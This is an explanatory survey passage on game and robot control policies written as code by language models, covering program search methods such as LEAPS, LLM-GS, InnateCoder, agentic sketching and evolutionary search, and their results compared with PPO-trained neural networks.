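# Game and robot policies written as code by language models, compared with neural agents

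## What it means to write a policy as code

A policy is the rule an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, uses to choose actions based on what it observes. For roughly a decade, the usual way to get a good policy has been to train a neural network by trial and error. The result is a neural policy, with the rule stored in the network's weights. A programmatic policy instead expresses the rule in source code, using if-statements, loops and arithmetic. Researchers used automated search to find such programs before language models could write code, and since about 2023 they have had language models write and revise them.

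Papers on policies written as code usually claim both that the code can play as well as a neural network and that people can read it. These claims are separate, because a program can score well and still be unreadable, or be clear and perform badly.

### One small game, two policies

CartPole is about the smallest game that shows the difference. A pole stands on a cart that slides along a track, attached by a hinge with no motor. At each step the agent observes four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right. Under the rules in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for a widely used library of test environments, each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or the game reaches its step limit, which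 is 200 in the older version and 500 in the newer.

The return is the total reward an agent collects in one episode, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. In CartPole, it is the number of steps the pole stays up. Each action taken in the game is one environment step, and papers usually measure the amount of training in these steps.

Here is a complete policy for the game. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, found it by automatic search, and the version below only swaps in plainer names:

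```
if sum(recent_cart_positions) - pole_velocity > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

Suppose the recent positions add up to 0.10 and the pole is turning to the right at 0.30. The difference is −0.20, so the cart goes right, to get back under the pole. With the same positions, it would go left if the pole's velocity were below 0.10. A reader can also quickly see that the program never uses the pole's angle, so a pole leaning one degree and a pole leaning ten degrees get the same push if they are turning at the same speed. The program's average return was 183 out of 200, below the 195 at which the benchmark counts the game as solved. A neural network trained on the same game averaged 197.5.

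A neural network for the same job might have two hidden layers of 64 units each, a common shape for small control problems. With four inputs and two outputs, it has 4,610 adjustable numbers. To choose a push, the computer multiplies the four observations by the first block of weights, squashes the results into a fixed range, repeats this with the second block, and compares two final scores. Anyone can print all 4,610 numbers, but no single one corresponds to "push toward the side the pole is falling to", and no line shows whether the angle matters. A person can still learn a good deal by feeding in observations and plotting the pushes, which works tolerably with four inputs and much less well with dozens. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that different sets of weights can produce the same behavior, so the weights are not a unique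 description of it.

Researchers usually train such a network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is also the neural baseline in many of the comparisons with code. The agent plays a batch of steps with its current weights, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20 percent from its old value in one round, which makes a single batch less likely to wreck the policy.

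Unlike the network, the CartPole program is simulatable, meaning a person can easily work out by hand what it will do in a given state. The idea comes from Lipton (2016), who asked in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton noted that this depends on two quantities, the size of the whole model and the computation needed for one answer. For example, a decision tree can have thousands of branches but need only ten tests for any particular case. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) applies both quantities to game and robot policies, using automatic measurements as a proxy for human readers.

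Lipton warns that long rule lists and deep trees can be harder to follow than a compact network, which matters more for this subject than the definition does. A policy written as code is readable only if the code is short and the reader understands its inputs. The example above is readable largely because "pole velocity" means something to the reader.

### Small languages and syntax trees

The CartPole program has a deliberately small vocabulary, consisting of a test, a sum over recent readings, the latest reading and a constant. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language with only the tests, actions and control structures that a task needs. This restriction keeps programs short and the number of possible programs low enough to search.

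The standard example in this field is Karel, a teaching language from 1981 in which a robot walks around a grid and handles markers. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, print the grammar of a reduced version in about ten lines. Karel can move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It can test whether the way is clear in front, to the left and to the right, and whether there is a marker underfoot. Programs combine these with "if", "while" and "repeat" (up to 19 times). There are no variables and no subroutines, so a Karel program cannot, for instance, store a count of the markers it has passed. A whole program can be this short:

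```
DEF run m(
  IF c( markersPresent c) i(
    pickMarker move
  i)
m)
```

The letters next to the brackets only mark matching pairs. If there is a marker on the robot's square, the robot picks it up and steps forward; otherwise it does nothing. Unlike the CartPole rule, a Karel program runs from top to bottom across many steps of the game, so the next action depends on both the current observation and the point the program has reached.

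A syntax tree is the same program laid out by its grammatical parts:

```
run
└── IF
    ├── test: markersPresent
    └── body
        ├── pickMarker
        └── move
```

The tree lets a computer edit a program safely, because replacing a branch with a new one built by the rules of the grammar always produces a valid program. Deleting a random character from the text would probably stop the program from running. Replacing "markersPresent" with "frontIsClear" gives one neighbor of this program, and replacing "move" with a loop that moves four times gives another. Hill climbing, the simplest search of this kind, tries a batch of neighbors, moves to one with a higher return, and stops when no neighbor in the batch is better.

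### Copying a neural driver into a program

Karel's world is easier to program for because it needs only a handful of discrete actions. Driving a car requires continuous steering and acceleration, and a small change in a program can turn a clean lap into a crash. In 2018, Verma and colleagues addressed this by using a trained network as a guide. They tested their approach in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with 29 sensor inputs.

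Neurally directed program search starts from a sketch, a handwritten template that fixes the program's general form and leaves blanks. In this case, the sketch required the policy to switch between PID controllers, which are standard in engineering. A PID controller sets its output from three terms: the current error (how far a reading is from its target), the sum of recent errors, and how fast the reading is changing. The sketch left open which sensors to use, when to switch controllers, and how heavily to weight each term.

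1. Train a neural driver by reinforcement learning, have it complete a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions. This network is the oracle, the source of the answers that the program will copy.
2. List short programs that fit the sketch, and tune their numbers until their outputs come close to the oracle's on the recorded readings. Race the resulting candidates and keep the one with the highest reward.
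3. Let that program drive a lap. It will get into positions the oracle never reached, such as heading for a wall. Run the oracle on those readings too and add its outputs to the record.
4. Generate programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers again, and move to the one with the smallest total distance from the oracle, Σ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, where e is the program, N is the network and h runs over the recorded histories.
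5. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops rising.

This kind of search copies an oracle because reward is a poor guide. Reward is totalled over a long drive and changes irregularly as the program changes, whereas distance from the oracle can be measured at every decision.

| Driver | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
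| Program, no "if" allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program, no oracle | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| Program, step 3 left out | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
| Program, no sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

The program did slightly worse than the network on one track and much worse on the other, but it was readable. The acceleration policy for Aalborg uses two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and position across the track. The target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the center line and 0.40 otherwise. Every other number is the same in both branches.

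The ablations also show that much of the driving ability came from the PID form that people had supplied. Without the sketch, the search found no policy that could finish the race. A single PID controller with tuned weights and no "if" statements was 0.04 seconds slower on the easier track and about six seconds slower on the harder one.

Verma and colleagues reported that the programs had one clear advantage over the networks, which was that they finished four tracks neither had trained on, while the networks crashed. For some years researchers took this as evidence that code generalizes better. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs were just driving more slowly, and retrained neural drivers with a reward that put less weight on speed. Only 17 of 45 training runs produced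 a driver that could finish its own training track, but between 69 and 100 percent of those drivers also finished each unseen track. This is good evidence that slower driving explains most of the programs' success on unseen tracks, though it doesn't change how readable the programs are.

The main drawback of the approach was the human labor it required. Someone had to know that switching PID controllers is a sensible way to drive and write that down in a form the search could use. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, objected that such templates must be redesigned for each task and limit what the search can find. They instead searched a learned space of number vectors that decode into programs, which removed the need for templates and the oracle but still required a small language. The search also took a lot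 of computation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, report that the Karel methods that followed ran candidate programs in the game tens of millions of times, and that search time grows exponentially as the language gets richer.

### What language models changed

Policy languages used to be small because methods assembled programs at random, and with a large vocabulary nearly all of those programs would be useless. A language model trained on large amounts of ordinary code writes plausible programs on the first attempt, so the language no longer has to be small. By 2023, the robotics system Code as Policies turned commands in everyday language into Python that called existing robot functions. Later methods dropped the command and gave the model only a score to maximize.

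In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) report a wider range of programs. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a Python description of the observations, the actions and the reward, and did not restrict the form of the policy. For some tasks it wrote simple controllers like those Verma and colleagues had built into their sketch. For randomly generated grid worlds it wrote full planning algorithms, though no template had included planning. These algorithms estimate from earlier play how the world responds to each action, and compute a route at every step. The method performed worse than standard reinforcement learning on simulated robots that need a separate torque for each joint.

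The wider range reduces simulatability, which Lipton ties to both the size of a model and the computation needed to run it. A page of Python that replans at every step is quick to read but requires far too much computation to work through by hand.

In all of this work, a language model writes the policy as a program, which then runs without the model during play. This makes it fast. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Atari programs took 11 microseconds per action, compared with 77 microseconds for a PPO network and 1.3 seconds for calling a language model at every move. The language model can have three roles in producing a program: proposing a first version, varying programs inside a search, and revising one program using evidence of how it played.

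Liu and colleagues used a language model to write candidate programs from a prompt that describes Karel's world and the task in English. A hill-climbing search then starts from those programs. Models were bad at writing Karel directly because their training text contains a lot of Python and hardly any Karel. The model therefore writes Python restricted to Karel's tests and actions, and a converter translates it into Karel.

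A language model can replace the random edit that cuts and regrows part of the syntax tree. The model receives one or more programs that scored well and writes an altered or combined version. An automatic evaluator scores the new programs, and a database keeps those that score well. *REFLEX* (2026) places FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and MLES in this family. The first two are general systems for evolving code, and MLES applies the same method to policies.

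Revising a program from evidence is closest to how a human programmer works. In the Atari experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 received its current program and a record of the game that program had just played. One early Pong program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five ticks later and cut the margin within which the paddle holds still from 8 pixels to 4. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game.

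In practice, the roles overlap. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill combine search and revision by sampling ten programs per round, keeping the best, and having the model write a reflection on it before the next round. Revision does not reliably improve a program. Of the 360 Atari games that Ahmed and colleagues ran, 72 percent scored below the best program already found in the same run, so their method always keeps a copy of the best one.

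## Searching a small policy language: latent spaces, syntax trees and language-model proposals

Changing one word in a Karel program that clears a room can make it spin on the spot instead, so a training algorithm has no smooth gradient to follow. The search has to work by trial and error, running a program, measuring its return and choosing another to try. Since 2021, researchers have tried several ways of choosing the next program, at first without language models and later with them.

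Most of this work uses the same ten Karel tasks. Trivedi and colleagues designed the first six. In FourCorners, for example, Karel has to put a marker in each corner of the grid, and in Harvester it has to pick one up from every square. In CleanHouse, markers are scattered around an apartment full of walls. A return of 1 means the program completed the task.

### Turning programs into vectors

LEAPS, a system built by Trivedi and colleagues, learns a space of vectors, called a latent program space, in which nearby vectors should decode to programs that behave alike. The search moves among these vectors rather than editing program text, so it should be able to improve a program in small steps.

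The training data are 50,000 random Karel programs unrelated to any particular task. A generator applies the grammar's rules with fixed probabilities, which Carvalho and colleagues list. A statement becomes a pair of statements 50 percent of the time, a single action 20 percent of the time and a "while" loop 15 percent of the time. Half of all actions are "move". The average program is 18 tokens long and the longest is 44.

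LEAPS learns the space with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder reads a program and outputs a probability distribution over vectors z. The decoder takes a vector drawn from that distribution and tries to write the program out again. Training minimizes

L = −E[log p(program | z)] + β · KL(q(z | program) ‖ p(z))

The first term is small when the decoder reproduces the original program. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard bell curve p. It keeps the programs close together, so the points between them also decode to usable programs. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

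This loss compares only text, and text can mislead. "Move, move" and "repeat twice: move" look different but do the same thing. LEAPS therefore adds two losses that compare behavior:

- Run the original program and the decoded one from the same random starting states, and measure the share of steps before their actions first differ. If they agree for six steps out of ten and then part, the score is 0.6, even if they agree again later. Running a program has no gradient, so LEAPS trains this part by reinforcement learning.
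- Give the vector z to another neural network, which has to predict the original program's actions state by state. Its errors do have a gradient, which flows back into the encoder. LEAPS has no further use for this network once training ends.

Given a task, LEAPS searches the latent space with the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of vectors around a center, decodes each one into a program, runs the programs and moves the center to the average of the vectors that scored best, then repeats.

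Trivedi and colleagues tested how well several versions of LEAPS could reproduce the behavior of programs not seen in training, with a maximum score of 1.1. The version with only the text loss averaged 0.67, and the full version, which adds the behavior losses, averaged 0.84. A network that learned to write programs token by token, with no latent space, averaged 0.56. On the most complex test program, this network mostly wrote long lists of actions instead of loops and conditions.

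Results on the tasks were mixed. LEAPS scored 0.81 on TopOff (adding a marker wherever one already lies), against 0.32 for a neural policy that received the whole grid as input. LEAPS also scored higher on FourCorners, by 0.45 to 0.29, but the network scored higher on Harvester, by 0.90 to 0.45. On CleanHouse LEAPS scored only 0.18 and the network scored zero. When Trivedi and colleagues enlarged the Maze task from an 8×8 grid to 100×100, LEAPS's programs still scored 1.00, while the score of a network with the same five sensors fell from 1.00 to 0.04. As with the racing programs, a gap like this depends partly on how the researchers trained the network.

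Trivedi and colleagues traced the Harvester result to the training data, because their own handwritten solution is longer and more complex than most of the random programs. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, confirmed the problem by training LEAPS on programs of at most 40 tokens and then having it reproduce action sequences of increasing length. Its score fell from 0.59 for sequences of 25 actions to 0.13 for sequences of 100. They also pointed out that LEAPS gives each program a single total return, which can't be used to separate a good first half from a bad second half.

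HPRL addresses both problems by chaining short programs. A neural network called the meta-policy takes the state of the grid as input and outputs a vector, which the decoder turns into a program. Karel runs that program until it ends or has taken 100 actions. The meta-policy then receives the reward earned so far and the new state of the grid, and outputs a vector for the next program. HPRL scored 1.00 on all six tasks when its meta-policy was trained with PPO.

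HPRL gives up some readability because its meta-policy, a neural network, chooses each program after seeing the grid. A different starting grid can therefore lead to a different chain of programs. A person can read the chain that played one episode, but the rule for choosing the programs is stored in network weights.

### Editing the syntax tree directly

Carvalho and colleagues asked whether the latent space helped, and tried hill climbing directly on syntax trees instead, which needs no training. Their method grows new branches with the same rule probabilities that LEAPS used to generate its training data. It tries 250 neighboring programs at a time and restarts from a new random program when none of them is better. Each run could test up to a million programs.

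Hill climbing solved all six original tasks. The table gives its average returns on the four harder tasks that came with HPRL. "Latent beam search" is Carvalho and colleagues' improved search of the LEAPS space, which keeps the 16 best candidates instead of averaging them into one center.

| Task | What Karel must do | LEAPS | HPRL | Latent beam search | Hill climbing on trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
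| DoorKey | Fetch a key, then put a marker on a goal in the next room | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | Cover the grid without stepping on a square twice | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | Put exactly one marker on every square | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | Move around without hitting an obstacle that keeps growing | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Some of LEAPS's weakness came from the cross-entropy method, since a better search of a latent space raised the Seeder score from 0.51 to 1.00. But every method that used a latent space stayed far behind on DoorKey and Snake.

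One possible explanation was that small edits to a syntax tree change behavior less abruptly than small moves in the latent space do. Carvalho and colleagues tested this by making up to ten random changes to a program in each space and measuring how long its actions still matched the original's. The results were about the same for both spaces, even though LEAPS had trained its latent space specifically to make behavior change gradually.

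Carvalho and colleagues found a difference between the latent space and the space of syntax trees when they looked at where searches get stuck. A search can stop at a local maximum, a program that beats all of its neighbors although better programs exist elsewhere. They ran the same hill climber in both spaces from 10,000 random starting points and counted how often it reached a given return before stopping. Searching syntax trees was never worse than searching the latent space and was often much better. On DoorKey, the latent space contained programs that score above 0.5, but the search did not find them.

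A space is easy to search only if neighboring programs behave similarly and include a better program often enough. LEAPS's training does not use the reward of any task. Hill climbing on syntax trees also struggled to find better programs. Only a tiny share of its runs got past 0.5 on DoorKey or Snake, and its average of 0.84 on DoorKey depended on many restarts.

### DoorKey with a language model's first draft

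DoorKey is a good example of what random editing does badly. Karel starts in the left of two rooms, with a wall between them. Picking up the marker in that room earns 0.5 and opens a door. Putting a marker on the goal in the right room earns the other 0.5. A solution has roughly this outline:

```
while there is no marker here:
    explore
pick up the marker
while there is no marker here:
    explore
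put down a marker
```

A program that stops after the third line scores 0.5. Adding part of the second stage doesn't raise the score until a single edit produces a version that works on at least some maps, and random edits seldom do that. The program's outline is obvious to anyone who has read the task description, but none of the Karel searches used the description until 2024.

LLM-GS, Liu and colleagues' language-model method, does use it. The model was the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt describes the map, the starting position and the goal, but gives no hint of how to program a solution. GPT-4 writes each program in restricted Python, which a converter turns into Karel, and also translates it into Karel itself in case the converter fails.

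Writing Python first mainly produced more programs that run. For StairClimber, 89 percent of the outputs were valid Karel programs, compared with 45 percent when GPT-4 wrote Karel directly. For Snake, the figures were 99 and 30 percent. The best program in each batch improved less. On DoorKey, its average score was 0.63 with Python first and 0.55 without, and on CleanHouse, writing Karel directly did slightly better.

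The search that follows is called Scheduled Hill Climbing. If GPT-4's program is nearly right, a small batch of neighbors should be enough to fix it. If the search is still going after hundreds of thousands of tries, it probably needs to look more widely. The number of neighbors k therefore grows with the number of programs tested so far, n:

log₂ k(n) = (1 − r(n)) · log₂ 32 + r(n) · log₂ 2048

Here r(n) rises from 0 to 1 along a sine curve over a budget of one million programs. As it rises, the number of neighbors the search tries at each step grows from 32 (2⁵) to 2,048 (2¹¹). When r is one half, the exponent is halfway between 5 and 11, so the search tries 2⁸, or 256, neighbors.

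On DoorKey, the GPT-4 program that Liu and colleagues examined had both stages but was bad at navigating the rooms. Its average return started at about 0.5, where the latent methods had stalled. It was a much better starting point, however, because it already had the second stage, so small improvements to its exploration could raise the return. The search reached a full solution within about 500,000 program evaluations, while the older methods had not converged after a million. Each evaluation covers 32 starting maps, so half a million evaluations come to 16 million episodes, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

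Liu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method:

- With random starting programs in place of GPT-4's, the search was slower and ended with lower returns, especially on DoorKey.
- A fixed batch of 32 neighbors suited CleanHouse and a fixed batch of 2,048 suited DoorKey. The schedule did about as well as the better choice on each.
- Searching the latent space from GPT-4's programs worked less well than editing their syntax trees.

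They then tested whether GPT-4 could improve the programs by itself. Over five rounds on DoorKey, it wrote 32 new programs per round with one of four kinds of feedback, from the simplest, a list of its earlier programs, to the most detailed, a record of the best program's actions and the line of code behind each one. The gains stopped within two rounds. This is limited evidence about revision in general, since it covers one task and a 2024 model that wrote 160 programs, while the search could test a million. Later models have revised programs more successfully, as in the Pong example above.

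### What the model gets from the language

Sadmine, Baier and Lelis (2024), in *Language Models Speed Up Local Search for Finding Programmatic Policies*, independently combined hill climbing with an older model, GPT-3.5. In their two-player games, the system repeatedly looks for a program that beats the ones it found before. For each search, GPT-3.5 makes five attempts. After the first, it sees a sample of what its previous attempt did. Hill climbing then starts from the best of the five.

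The game Poachers & Rangers is trivial for a person. The ranger wins by defending every gate that the poacher attacks, so the best program defends all 60 gates. That program is long because the language has no loops and each gate must be listed. Against a poacher that attacks only gate 1, hill climbing usually finds the shortest winning program, which defends only gate 1. GPT-3.5 often proposed defending gates 1, 2 and 3. With GPT-3.5's proposals, the system covered all 60 gates in fewer than 20 games, while search alone progressed slowly.

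MicroRTS is a much harder test, a small real-time strategy game in which each side gathers resources, trains units and tries to destroy the other. GPT-3.5 could write a winning program only in the early rounds, when its opponents were weak, but its programs were still good starting points for the search. On a 32×32 map, the same system without the model needed about ten times as many games to reach a win rate of around 60 percent.

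Sadmine and colleagues then replaced the names in the game's programming language with meaningless ones. For example, a test called "hasNumberOfUnits" became "b1", though the prompt still explained what it did. On the one map where they tried this, the system performed worse than the same search without a language model. Much of the model's useful knowledge evidently came from the English words in the language, which also make the programs readable to people. When they withheld the sample of actions from the last attempt, the system performed about as well as search alone.

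### Keeping the parts of weak programs

The methods so far start from the language model's best complete program. Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, in *InnateCoder*, expected the complete programs to be weak and kept their parts. Their system works as follows:

1. Before any play, ask a language model for 100 programs (for Karel) or 120 (for MicroRTS).
2. Cut each program into all the branches of its syntax tree. For example, "if b then c1 c2" gives the whole statement, "c1 c2", "c1" and "c2". The bare condition "b" drops out because it cannot issue an action.
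3. Give every fragment the same few hundred game states and record the action it chooses in each. Where several fragments have identical records, keep only one.
4. Run hill climbing with 1,000 neighbors per step. With probability 0.4, replace a branch with a random new one, as before. Otherwise, replace it with a stored fragment of the same grammatical type.

In reinforcement learning, each fragment is an option, which is a small policy that runs for some number of steps and then returns control. This one comes from a finished MicroRTS program:

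```
for (Unit u)
    u.train(Worker, EnemyDir, 3)
```

It trains up to three workers on the side facing the enemy. A random edit would need several lucky choices to produce it, whereas InnateCoder can insert it in one step. Step 3 also matters because many random edits change a program's text without changing what it does, and testing those edits wastes games.

The language models' own programs did poorly on every task, but hill climbing usually needed fewer games to learn when it used fragments of those programs. Libraries of 300 to 1,400 options performed worse than one of 5,000, and increasing the size to 30,000 brought no further gain. Model quality seems to have mattered little, since replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 made no significant difference in MicroRTS.

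Moraes and colleagues also built libraries from randomly generated programs. In MicroRTS, these libraries were worse than having no library. In Karel they sometimes helped, probably because people had tuned the probabilities of Karel's grammar by hand. The searches without a language model therefore also started with some human knowledge.

An extended version of the paper, *InnateCoder* (2025), reports returns for a harsher form of Karel in which bumping into a wall ends the episode. After 100,000 episodes, InnateCoder scored 1.00 on CleanHouse, compared with 0.59 for hill climbing alone and 0.82 for HPRL. In the same order, the scores were 0.93, 0.77 and 0.53 on Seeder, and 0.49, 0.44 and 0.38 on DoorKey, so none of the methods solved DoorKey. These figures are not comparable with those of LLM-GS, which had easier rules and a far larger budget.

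For MicroRTS, Moraes and colleagues picked nine finished programs at random and played them on four maps against the winners of the last three annual competitions. People wrote two of the winners, COAC and Mayari. The third, RAISocketAI, is a neural agent that was trained with more computation than InnateCoder. The table shows win rates in percent, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Models that supplied the options | COAC | Mayari | RAISocketAI | Average |
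|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.75 | 71.25 | 36.25 | 53.75 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.79 | 58.17 | 70.00 | 57.32 |
| Both | 70.14 | 46.39 | 72.92 | 63.15 |

On average, the programs can compete with strong opponents, but their results against individual opponents are erratic. Adding GPT-4o's options to Llama's lowered the win rate against Mayari by 12 points. Moraes and colleagues suggest that this happens because the system practices only against programs in its own small language, while the three champions are not limited to that language. Each row covers only nine programs, so chance could also explain much of the variation.

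The extended paper also compares InnateCoder with PPO on one 16×16 map, giving each 300 million game steps. InnateCoder won more than 70 percent of the matches. It took under 36 hours on a single processor core, while PPO took about three days on a machine with a graphics card. Map size probably affects such results. Sadmine and colleagues report that in the 2023 competition a neural policy did better than programs on small maps, where precise control of each unit decides the game, but worse on large ones, where overall strategy counts for more.

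### Sketches with holes

Karel and MicroRTS both divide the world into squares. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved to continuous space. They built 14 small games, including mazes, chases, dodgeball and football, and designed one language for all of them. At every step, the character chooses a direction to turn toward, whether to walk forward and whether to press a "use" button. It senses its surroundings mostly by casting a ray in some direction and measuring how far the ray travels before hitting something.

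The language also has an operator that compares possible directions and returns the one with the highest value of some formula. One of the policies that Gumin and colleagues found, for walking to a goal through a maze, comes to this when rewritten in plainer words:

```
if clear distance ahead > 1.25
   or distance to goal < 2 × clear distance toward goal:
    go toward the goal
else:
    go in the direction d with the highest value of
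        clear distance along d
        × alignment of d with the goal
        × alignment of d with a heading 45° to the right of the goal
```

The program has no map or memory. It can escape narrow dead ends because it favors long clear paths, but it may fail in wide ones, or in mazes that require walking away from the goal for a while.

Gumin and colleagues gave three methods 20 minutes on each game. The simplest was exhaustive search, which builds every expression in the language from the smallest upward and tests those that form a complete policy. This is difficult because the number of expressions grows so fast. Even in a toy language with one variable and one function of two inputs, the number of expressions up to depth d is N(d) = 1 + N(d − 1)², which gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330 as depth increases.

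To slow this growth, the search discards any expression that matches one of several dozen "antipatterns". For example, "if not b then X else Y" is redundant because "if b then Y else X" does the same thing. Discarding an expression also removes every larger expression that would have contained it. Some antipatterns also rule out programs that aren't redundant, which Gumin and colleagues accept to make the search smaller.

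The scoring rule also saves time. A policy's score is its lowest result over 5 to 50 random levels, so the search can drop a candidate as soon as it does worse on one level than the best policy's score. On average, a candidate needed only 1.07 runs.

The second method was a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 at its "Extra High" reasoning setting, which wrote complete policies and tested them. The third, agentic sketching, gave the same agent the exhaustive search as a tool. The agent writes a sketch with one hole in it and limits the size of the expression that can fill it. The tool tries every expression that fits, plays the game with each and returns the best ones. The agent can then revise the sketch, raise the limit or try a different plan. It can also add its own antipatterns. For instance, if the hole lies in a branch that runs only when the character's hands are empty, the agent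 can rule out expressions that check for empty hands again. Verma and colleagues' racing programs also came from sketches, but a person had to write those sketches.

| Method | Average score (search = 1) | Policies tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search on a laptop processor | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 |

The agent alone did better than exhaustive search in only one game, the maze. In ButtonCheese, a mouse scores by eating cheese that appears when it presses a button. Exhaustive search found a policy that circles the button, pressing it until cheese fills the map before going to eat. The agent did not find this policy. When shown it afterward and asked why, the agent usually attributed the failure to a narrow reading of the task and too little exploration. A model's account of its own failure is weak evidence,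 but this one is consistent with the agent having tested 539 policies while the search tested almost two million.

Agentic sketching beat exhaustive search in 12 of the 14 games, tied in one and lost at dodgeball, probably because it could reach larger programs. Within 20 minutes, exhaustive search reached expressions of at most 10 to 30 parts, depending on the game. The agent's largest sketches had between 27 and 111 parts, and the search only had to fill the hole. The agent's extra antipatterns raised the score in eight games and made no difference in the other six. Agentic sketching achieved these results even though the language model's processing took up 91 percent of the time. The result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding on DoorKey, where GPT-4, a much older model, supplied the overall plan and search worked out the details. A stronger model or a time limit longer than 20 minutes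 could still change how the two methods rank.

Gumin and colleagues also trained a PPO network on each game for 100 million frames, which took 140 minutes on average. PPO had a higher average score than any program method, but only because of two games. In ButtonCats it scored 157, compared with 24 for agentic sketching, and in Chase it scored 35, compared with 8. The ButtonCats network learned to circle a button and press it very rapidly. The programs use the same trick, but their language does not let them press as often. In Chase, the network learned to bump into its target several times in quick succession.

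PPO's score averages about 1.56 times that of exhaustive search over 13 games, excluding football, where the search score is negative. Without ButtonCats and Chase, PPO's average drops to 0.63, while that of agentic sketching stays at 1.23. PPO beat agentic sketching in three games, tied in one and lost in ten. It scored zero at dodgeball, where the agent earns nothing until it picks up a ball, throws it and hits a moving target. Random play early in training almost never gets that far. Program search is easier because the language already has words for the ball and the target, so many short programs use both.

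The scoring rule probably puts PPO at a disadvantage, because PPO trains for a high average rather than a good worst case. In a game of avoiding cats, PPO averaged 3,031 but scored only 595 on its worst level. Gumin and colleagues give no averages for the programs, so it is unclear how the methods would rank by average score. The programs are also at a disadvantage, because their language contains only one numerical constant, 2.5. The search can double it or multiply it by other quantities, but it cannot tune a distance or a delay to a particular game.

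## Evolving policy code with a language model as the source of variation

Gumin and colleagues could test almost two million programs per game because their programming language was small. Evolutionary code search usually works in Python, with a language model writing every edit. It also keeps a population of programs, whereas hill climbing keeps only one.

### The loop, step by step

Most systems follow roughly these steps:

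1. Start with a few seed programs. People can write them, or the language model can write them from a description of the task.
2. Run each program in the environment and score it, usually by its average return over K episodes: f = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K.
3. Choose one or more parents, favoring programs with high scores.
4. Put the parents' code and scores into a prompt, along with the task description and often some notes on how the parents failed.
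5. Have the language model write a new program.
6. Check that the program runs and returns legal actions. If it doesn't, give it the lowest possible score or send the error message back to the model.
7. Score the new program, add it to the population, drop the weakest programs and return to step 3.

Step 3 decides how greedy the search is. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, rank the population and pick the program at rank r with probability proportional to e^(−c·r), so a larger c concentrates the search on the leaders. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, pick the program with the highest value of

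average score + c · √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of picks so far and n is how often this program has been the parent. The second term gives neglected programs another chance.

A random edit replaces part of a program without regard to how the program failed. A language model can adjust the braking threshold after being told that most crashes followed a fast descent near the ground. It can also add a whole mechanism at once. Li and colleagues evolved Python programs for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three simulated boats, starting from handwritten strategies. One of the model's additions simulates the next 1.5 seconds for each of 23 headings before choosing one. Another stops a boat from changing roles when it is deep in enemy territory. Neither was in the handwritten strategies, and a random edit would have to get many lines right at once to produce either.

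The lookahead adapts a robotics method from 1997, so the model was applying a known technique where it was useful, which is still more than random mutation does. The size of this advantage is less clear. Hu and colleagues, for example, left conventional genetic programming out of their comparison because it would have needed a hand-designed language for each task.

A population of programs tends to fill up with near-copies of its best member. To counter this, Li and colleagues divide theirs into four "islands" of 50 programs that evolve separately, and copy two programs to the next island every 15 rounds. They also randomly vary the instruction to the model, from tuning constants to designing a completely different algorithm.

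This evolutionary loop comes from work in mathematics. FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2024, evolved short programs that improved results on the cap set problem, a question about how many points one can choose with no three in a line. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports that FunSearch used about a million evaluations. According to *REFLEX*, AlphaEvolve (2025) uses several language models. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), also from 2024, stores a short statement of the idea with each program and evolves both.

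### Landing a spacecraft with 45 model calls

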